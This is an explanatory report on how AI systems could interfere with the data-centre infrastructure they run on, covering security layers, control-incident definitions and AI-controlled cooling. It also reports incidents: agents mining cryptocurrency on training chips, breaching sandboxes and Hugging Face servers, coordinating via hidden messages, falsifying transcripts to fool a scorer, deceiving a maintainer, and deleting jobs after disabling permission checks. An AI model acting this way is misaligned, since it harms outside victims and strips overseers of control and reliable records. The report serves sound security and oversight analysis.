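# Physical security, alarms and server locations when AI systems can reach the infrastructure they run on

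## What does an AI system run on, and who could interfere with it?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the chips developers use to train AI models or run them for users. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, until the model works well. The weights make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A model also needs operating infrastructure: software to schedule its work, servers and a network to carry it out, electricity, cooling, and a building. Most of this infrastructure is at a fixed address, and a person or program with access to one part can often affect the rest.

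Physical security staff look after fences, locks, guards and alarms, while computer security staff look after accounts, networks and logs. Official guidance follows the same division. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. This division is harder to keep when AI systems can act on the computers around them, because of how the layers connect.

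### The layers, from the fence inwards

The first layer is the site, which includes the land, its fence and gates, and the places where cables and pipes enter. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), distinguishes intruders who use force from those who use stealth. It advises owners to deter and detect forceful intruders and delay them until a response arrives. For stealthy intruders, it instead recommends putting barriers and detection as close to the asset as possible. Someone who has passed the fence but not the walls can mainly disrupt operations by damaging cables or outdoor equipment, since reading or changing a model from there is much harder.

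Servers stand in data halls, and telecommunications companies connect their lines to the site in rooms that NPSA and the trade call meet-me rooms. An access control system, made up of badge readers, locks and the software behind them, determines who may open which door. An intrusion alarm is a set of sensors that report unauthorised entry to people who can respond. A person standing in a data hall can switch machines off, take disks away or attach equipment. A program that controls the access control system can read who has come and gone, change who may enter, and keep a technician out, but it cannot carry anything away.

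The computers that control power and cooling are called operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. In a data centre, this includes the computers that control pumps, breakers and valves, as well as building automation and physical access control, so door locks are in the same category as cooling. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has observed that organisations increasingly put AI into OT.

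A building management system runs and monitors a building's cooling, ventilation and related equipment. In a data centre it usually controls heating, air conditioning and humidity, and NPSA warns that a disruption to any one of these could cause an outage. Someone with access to this system can read equipment data, change settings and stop the servers by causing an outage, but this access doesn't let them see the model.

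The servers hold the accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Each server also has a small management chip on its main board that lets administrators monitor, restart and troubleshoot the machine remotely. This chip works independently of the server's operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can report temperature, power draw and fan speed, change start-up settings, control how the machine boots, and install new firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system and even a new disk. For many purposes, remote access to the management chip is therefore as good as physical access to the server.

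A network connects the servers into a training cluster, in which tens of thousands of accelerators may work on one model and must keep exchanging partial results. Someone with access to the network can read unencrypted traffic, alter it, or delay it enough to stall the whole job. The network may also extend beyond the site. Microsoft, for example, links data centres in different places by dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that training across several sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure and to interception.

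The control plane is the administrative software that starts, stops, moves and configures jobs and machines. Guo and Tomlinson place it in a "management zone", along with the records of who has which permissions and the monitoring that produces software alerts (automatic reports of suspicious activity on a computer or network). An administrator here can end a training run, reassign its chips to another job or grant new permissions. If the same account also controls the monitoring, its holder can switch off the alerts that would have revealed the change.

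A job is a single running task, such as a training run or a session in which a model answers a user. An AI agent runs as a job and consists of a model plus software that gives the model tools to run commands, open files or call other services. What the agent can read, change or stop depends on what its job is allowed to access. Operators often confine the job in a container or virtual machine, a software partition that separates it from other work on the same server. Guo and Tomlinson count escapes from such partitions among the threats, since a program that gets out may reach the underlying server or the memory of neighbouring jobs. An agent cannot normally open its own weights as a file. The US research organisation RAND (2024) noted in its study of how to secure weights that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all of its weights.

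### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort harm by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. Integrity means that it is correct and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means that it works when its users need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, takes all three as its objectives.

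A training run loses confidentiality when someone copies the model's weights or a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the partly trained model that engineers store at intervals. Copying doesn't interrupt the run, so its operators may not notice.

Integrity can fail without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a chip makes an arithmetic error without reporting it, and the wrong number enters the training. Guo and Tomlinson describe this as a hardware fault that arises because manufacturers' tests miss many defective chips. They also cite research in which deliberate tampering with the memory of graphics processors, the most common accelerators, substantially degraded a model's accuracy.

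On availability, they write that a single failed server can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks, and that attacks on power or cooling can also deny service. At the largest sites, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Operators therefore learn little from an interruption alone and could mistake sabotage for a routine hardware failure.

How much engineers can recover depends on which of the three has happened. After a stoppage, they can restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. After corruption, a checkpoint helps only if it dates from before the damage, so they must first work out when the damage began. If someone has copied the weights, nobody can reliably get the copy back.

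### Three sources of interference

An outside attacker has no legitimate access and must first get in through the network, the supply chain, the fence or a member of staff. Such attackers range from lone amateurs to governments. Thiergart and colleagues plan for the top of the range, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state might go to such trouble because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a training site concentrates an unprecedented amount of value in one place, as equipment, weights, algorithms and data.

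The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors and repair staff. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation. This includes employees who mean no harm but let a stranger follow them through a secure door or ignore a message to install a security update. CISA also distinguishes physical sabotage, which harms facilities or equipment, from virtual sabotage, which disrupts operations by technical means. At a data centre, one person may have the access needed for both.

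The remaining source is the AI system itself, through access that its operators gave it or that it obtained. CISA's definition of an insider refers to persons, but several authors have since extended it to AI. Guo and Tomlinson call AI agents "insiders" because of their autonomy. Thiergart and colleagues treat models as a distinct form of insider threat if they are misaligned (working towards ends their developers did not intend) or if an attacker has compromised them. Their draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. They reason that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against a misaligned model, and they expect to address the problem more directly in later versions.

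*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes an AI system's own acts from an attacker's. It uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", in keeping with a presidential order of September 2026. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so if an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a document, the agencies treat the action as instructed, with the attacker as its source.

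This definition applies regardless of the system's aim, so misreading its task is enough. The wider term "unauthorised action" means any action by an AI system outside what its operators permitted, whatever the cause. The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve a break-in. One of the agencies' hypothetical examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators, the devices that move or switch things.

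Computer security and physical security meet in that example. A burglar has to work inwards from outside the fence, whereas an AI agent starts at the innermost layer, in a job on a server. It has no body, so it can affect the building only through other computers or through people. But the door locks, the cooling controls and many of the alarms are computers or depend on them, and some of these may share a network with the servers. The AI system would then be on the same network as the equipment used to guard it, and a failure of computer security could become a failure of physical security as well. Human attackers can exploit the same connection, but they have to break in or be employed there first, while the AI system already runs on those servers as part of its normal work.

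An AI system could do harm this way only if it had a way out of its job, a network path to the building's controls, and an account or a flaw that let it operate them, and if no manual or hard-wired safeguard stopped it. NPSA asks owners whether their building management system is "connected to client networks" and whether anyone has assessed its vulnerabilities. These questions are evidence of concern, but little evidence of how common such connections are. They are harder to answer when different organisations run the building and the model. The data centre's provider tends to run the building management system, while the model's developer may be only a tenant, so the people who watch the model may not know how the building's controls connect.

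One remedy is an air gap, which means the protected system has no network connection to the outside, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Wireless links complicate this idea. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to proposals for a security standard, one of which added "or wirelessly" to an older definition that mentioned only physical connection.

An air gap also protects only against threats from outside it, so it does not separate the cooling controls from the model's servers if both are inside the same gap. Many operators cannot use an air gap around a model that serves the public because, as RAND pointed out, common commercial uses require the model to be available online.

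### Computing power and model weights

An intruder who wants to steal the weights may get in the same way as one who wants to disrupt the machines, but the two threats call for different defences. RAND studied only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and left out integrity and availability, though it acknowledged that they matter. Its main reason was that weights are the product of everything spent on making a model, and a thief can copy them. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief would avoid that expense and need only the model's structure and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Thiergart (2025) added in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that a thief can also remove the safety training.

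The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them harder to steal because defenders can watch for large outward transfers or make them impossible. Thiergart and colleagues propose physically limiting how fast data can leave the most protected part of the network, so that the weights stay inside even if other defences fail.

Such a limit does not prevent interference with computing power, which means stopping it, diverting it or corrupting its results. A command to end a job or change a cooling setting is tiny, and nothing has to leave the building. Diversion means using chips for something their operator did not approve. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. An AI system that copied its own weights onto diverted chips in the same hall would be doing both, and the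 transfer might never cross the outer boundary where the limit applies.

How seriously to take the risk of sabotage is a matter of judgement. Thiergart argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as AI systems take over more of AI research, because either of two evenly matched rivals could gain a decisive advantage by delaying the other, and because covert corruption might waste a developer's resources for a long time before anyone found it. She also said that nobody knows how long a developer would need to recover, or whether it could. Her argument is a forecast without measurements behind it, but the judgement affects how a site is built. In the draft standard that she and her colleagues later wrote, a building's construction rules depend on whether its owner wants to prevent only the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also sabotage, the theft of algorithms and threats from autonomous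 AI. A building designed only to prevent theft may protect the weights but still be easy to shut down.

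## How much control over data centres have AI systems been given?

Data centre operators already give some AI systems an account and network access to the equipment around them, because automation saves electricity and staff time. Some of these systems only read sensor data or logs. Others recommend changes, which staff then make. Some make changes themselves once a person approves them, and those with the most authority act without approval, usually within limits that engineers set beforehand.

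"AI" here covers two different kinds of software. A cooling controller is typically a machine-learning model that engineers fit to one plant's sensor data, and it can output only settings such as fan speeds. An AI agent can try any command that its account and tools allow, so giving it the same independence carries more risk.

### From advice to control at Google

Machine learning has helped to run data centres for more than 15 years, according to *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025). Smolaks is an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators. Much of the software he describes only reads data, to track the health of equipment, flag poor performance or rank alarms. *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk* (O'Brien, 2025) gives the example of a Siemens assistant that answers engineers' questions about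 performance and machine errors. Operators have also used language models to draft operating procedures. Smolaks wants an experienced manager to review every draft, because a mistake could affect the equipment when staff follow the procedure.

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended cooling settings, and data centre managers decided whether to adopt them. DeepMind announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. But the operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. In August 2018 Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly at several sites.

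Google's AI system for cooling data centres adjusted fans, ventilation and other equipment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a similar controller that sets fan speeds and water flow in the units that cool the server floors. It first learns how the building responds by trying random variations within safe bounds.

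Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain how Google's AI controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI took readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety limits and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it before acting.

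Google built eight safety mechanisms. The AI estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the rest against limits the operators had written, and the local control system then applied its own limits. Software continuously monitored for violations and put the plant into a neutral state if it found one, with a gradual handover to prevent sudden changes. The site and the AI stayed in constant communication. Conventional control rules served as a backup, and staff could override the AI at any time.

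The local check is the most important of these mechanisms for security, because it can reject a bad command even if the AI has made a mistake or been tampered with. The design needs this check because it deliberately connects computers in the cloud to the cooling plant. Gamble and Gao discuss the mechanisms as a way to keep the plant safe and reliable, and do not consider an attacker who has taken over the AI.

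Google reported that the saving grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, measured by the energy needed for each unit of cooling. The company had kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting a smaller saving in return for reliability.

Research papers report lower savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the original 40% claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, and documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres with a different method. It also cites energy savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial facilities. These trials measured different things against different baselines,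 so they do not show which controller is best. Even a saving of about 9% gives the owner of a large site a reason to let an AI system control the cooling.

### What operators would allow

Most operators remain reluctant to give AI systems control. In its annual survey, the Uptime Institute asks data centre owners and operators to select any number of tasks for which they would let AI make operational decisions, assuming it has been adequately trained on historical data. Smolaks reported the 2025 answers, and *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reported those from April and May 2026.

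| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Drafting operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

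In both years, support was much lower for uses in which the software would act on equipment. The changes between years in the two equipment rows are small enough to be due to chance, even if both groups were random samples of the industry.

Operators' answers changed more clearly on a separate question about the benefits of AI. The share who expect AI to lower the risk of human error fell by 11 percentage points, to 40% of 618 respondents. Donnellan and colleagues think operators are probably reacting to repeated reports of AI errors in other businesses.

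The survey measures what operators would permit, not how many have installed such systems. Uptime also didn't specify a type of AI, so one respondent may have had a cooling controller in mind and another a chatbot.

Products that set cooling equipment automatically are already on the market. Vigilent, a US company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage. It credits safeguards that provide full cooling if the AI control has a problem. This is the supplier's own claim, though the safeguard resembles Google's fallback to conventional rules. Smolaks knew of no product in September 2025 that could configure electrical and mechanical equipment fully automatically. Such software would have to account for the physical layout of the site.

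Operators are only beginning to use language models for this work. In February 2025, O'Brien described many of the benefits of letting AI agents control a data centre as theoretical. Donnellan and colleagues found that by 2026 many operators had begun experimenting with generative AI, and some of the largest suppliers of data centre management software were adding language models to their products. Staff shortages may encourage this. In 2026, 53% of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, and O'Brien suggests that AI control could take over tasks where skilled people are unavailable.

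### Joining the computers to the building

The people who run a training cluster and the people who run its power and cooling usually use separate software. Frazão and Arnaud argue in *From the Cluster to the Circuit* that AI outages tend to start in the gap between the two. Both work for Equinix, a data centre company that sells a way to close that gap. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. With automated maintenance, Meta still achieved 90% effective training time.

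Equinix's product streams readings from a building's sensors and equipment to Mission Control, Nvidia's software for running a cluster. The readings cover the power drawn on each circuit, temperature and humidity, and the state of mechanical and electrical equipment. Mission Control can restart a failed job from its latest checkpoint without human help, and the readings help identify a suitable circuit for the restarted job. It can also match the chips' power draw to what the circuit can supply. A technician still has to repair a leak or an overloaded circuit.

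In this arrangement, information flows from the building to the cluster, and Frazão and Arnaud describe no commands going the other way. They also do not say whether a learned model or ordinary automation makes the decisions. But a sensor reading can now influence where a job runs and how much power its chips receive, so a false reading could disrupt computing without anyone touching a server.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes controllers that schedule computing jobs and manage airflow together, a method researchers later extended to sites in different locations. Such a controller has authority over both the computers and the cooling.

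### Agents inside an AI developer

At least one developer has given AI systems far broader authority on the computing side. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on the agents that do its internal research and engineering work. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

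Software screens every action before these agents carry it out, as The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* also reported. In August, it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that the agents seldom attempt anything harmful, or that the software misses some of what they attempt. A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent cases.

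Anthropic also rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. These ratings describe how the company divides up its research and reveal little about which machines or accounts an agent can change.

None of the three news reports lists the agents' permissions. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine. Anthropic argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but it acknowledges that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as it gives agents more access. According to Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't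 the job*, the company has also used Claude for more than a year in incident response, the work of dealing with failures in running services.

Human approval becomes harder to maintain as agents do more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work. Google's operators had met the same problem with cooling recommendations, so Google removed the manual step. Anthropic's automated screening lets agents work without waiting for a person, but safety then depends on the monitor and on how much of the agents' work it covers.

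### An agent that deleted other people's work

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's own report of that name, describes an accident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs.

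Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it cannot confirm this because it was not logging that employee's use of AI and its automated monitoring did not cover the agents involved. The blog's author agrees on the facts but puts more weight on how Anthropic learned of the agents. It found out because the jobs had disappeared, and its monitoring had raised no warning.

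According to the commentary, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks, though its later monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

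Google's cooling system had a separate on-site controller that could refuse the AI's commands, but on Anthropic's cluster, nothing stopped the deletion once the permission checks were off.

### Which layers AI systems can change

AI systems most clearly have write access, the ability to change something as well as read it, to the control plane and the jobs it manages. The deletion at Anthropic involved general-purpose agents on a working cluster, and the company describes routine access that extends to whole internal services. It is unclear from Anthropic's statements whether its agents can also install firmware, change the network between servers or grant permissions to other accounts.

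AI can also change cooling, but the well-documented examples are specialised controllers with a short list of settings and independent limits. They are poor evidence of what would happen if an operator gave a language-model agent the same account. There is less evidence about power equipment. Mission Control can change how much electricity the chips draw, which is much more limited than being able to open a breaker or reconfigure the supply. The 16% of operators who would allow automatic configuration in 2026 were stating a preference, so the figure doesn't show how many had actually allowed it.

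Uptime's survey question does not list door locks or intrusion alarms among its tasks, and Frazão and Arnaud do not include them in their description of Equinix's telemetry, so neither source can show whether operators have connected AI to physical security.

The largest gap in the public evidence is about whether any one AI system at a working site can change both the computing jobs and the building's equipment. A survey of attitudes cannot settle this, so operators would have to disclose the permissions they have granted. Donnellan and colleagues expect public case studies to remain scarce for some time. They found that the few operators with experience of specialised AI are reluctant to share their results, for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

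## Have AI systems interfered with computers they were not allowed to touch?

Several organisations have reported AI agents going further than their operators permitted. In one case, an agent used the chips it was training on for other work. In another, agents gained administrator rights over part of their developer's computing cluster and broke into a different company's servers. All the cases below happened while people were training or testing models, usually with some safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

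### Mining cryptocurrency on the training chips

The case most directly relevant to a system's own computing power involves an agent called ROME. A research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights towards whatever earned a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large amounts of arithmetic.

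The researchers first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a misconfigured network control or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent issuing the commands. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. In one instance, it had also opened a connection from a server to an outside machine, which can let someone in past the firewall.

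No prompt included a request for mining or for the connection, and the tasks required neither. The agent did not need access to the building or a stolen password because its job was already running on the chips.

The researchers describe the incident in only a few paragraphs and don't say when it happened, how many chips the agent diverted, or how long the mining ran before the firewall reported it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an attempt at mining, while the researchers write that the agent did divert computing power and raise their costs. The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but they show much less about why it issued them.

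### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident became known in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to seal them off from the internet and the rest of its systems. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server that they all shared.

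According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began in May with this package server. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to break through the package server to reach them and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on the server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the server, and their heavy use brought it down on 4 July.

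OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The new runs involved at least tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the agents they studied used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

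On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages on the replacement server. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days to send more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some of the agents that received them passed work on to others. Around 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

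The agents got in through login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. On 11 July they extracted data from a Hugging Face server and then, that afternoon, ran their own commands on one. In under 13 hours they went from that first server to administrator-level access in several clusters. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the working software, but nobody merged it.

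Agents also interfered with OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July an agent replaced a trusted file on the package server with its own version, trying to get a test machine to run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 19 July agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator rights over the package server. From there they became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They also gained access to services that store passwords and manage permissions, and set up connections that could have exposed some internal machines to the internet.

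This part of the incident reached the control plane. METR did not investigate it, so the public account depends on OpenAI. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

### Who realised what, and when

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

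On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own models were probably responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

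OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI writes that even after the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response.

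### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found a more unusual motive.

Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag without using the assigned flaw. They expected to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

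In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. METR's account is more detailed, but its investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could redact non-public information from their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading, and they found several errors in its work. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

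### Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Of 141,006 test runs it reviewed, six had led to break-ins at three outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

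According to Anthropic, Claude used a connection that was already open and made no deliberate attempt to leave the test environment, although the title of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) suggests an escape.

Three Claude models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. The model had considered that the attack might be real, but dismissed the possibility, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. The third, an internal research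 model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left for them.

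In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The agents did not try to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

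### How long detection took

The times below run from the first known unauthorised action in each case to the point at which someone recognised it.

| Case | What the agents reached | Who noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Chips and network connections of its training servers | Cloud provider's firewall | Not reported |
| OpenAI, June | Administrator rights over the package server | OpenAI's staff, after an outage | 9 days |
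| Hugging Face | Production servers and clusters | Hugging Face | Within 3 days |
| Hugging Face | The same | OpenAI | 9 days |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Control plane of a research cluster | OpenAI's monitoring | Same day |
| Anthropic | Servers and data of three outside organisations | Anthropic, reviewing old transcripts | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| AISI | A public code platform and its users | AISI's network monitoring | Up to 3 days |

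General security tools raised most of these alarms. ROME's developers learned of the mining from a firewall and saw no sign of it in their training curves. AISI's first warning was traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The institute acknowledges that it had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test.

The Anthropic case took the longest to detect and produced the fewest signs. Nothing crashed, and because the connection was already open, no traffic crossed a boundary that anyone was watching. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic thinks real-time monitoring of the test logs would have exposed the problem sooner.

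People could act fast once they understood what was happening. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents at Hugging Face spread from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours, so even a company that notices within three days may be too late.

### Faulty tests, high scores or a lasting habit

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators had asked whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had gone to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were involved. It is less clear how much the incidents reveal about the models themselves.

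Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Poor test design contributed. In OpenAI's testing, no model has ever solved any of 198 ExploitGym tasks, many of which are probably impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, errors in some prompts led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI also hadn't told its agents what they must not do on the internet.

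These faults explain why agents got stuck or found a way out, but they don't fully explain what the agents did next. OpenAI's instructions made clear that only the assigned flaw counted. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising in their reasoning that it was out of scope. Some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

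The pursuit of a high score explains some of this interference. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent involved "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

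However, score-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks, for instance by trying to take down their target programs so that others could learn from the result. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI suspects that its models learned in training that working together brings better results, and applied this to agents they were never meant to interact with. The mining is even harder to explain as score-seeking, because ROME's tasks did not require it. Its developers call this a side effect of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, but they don't show what led the agent to mine.

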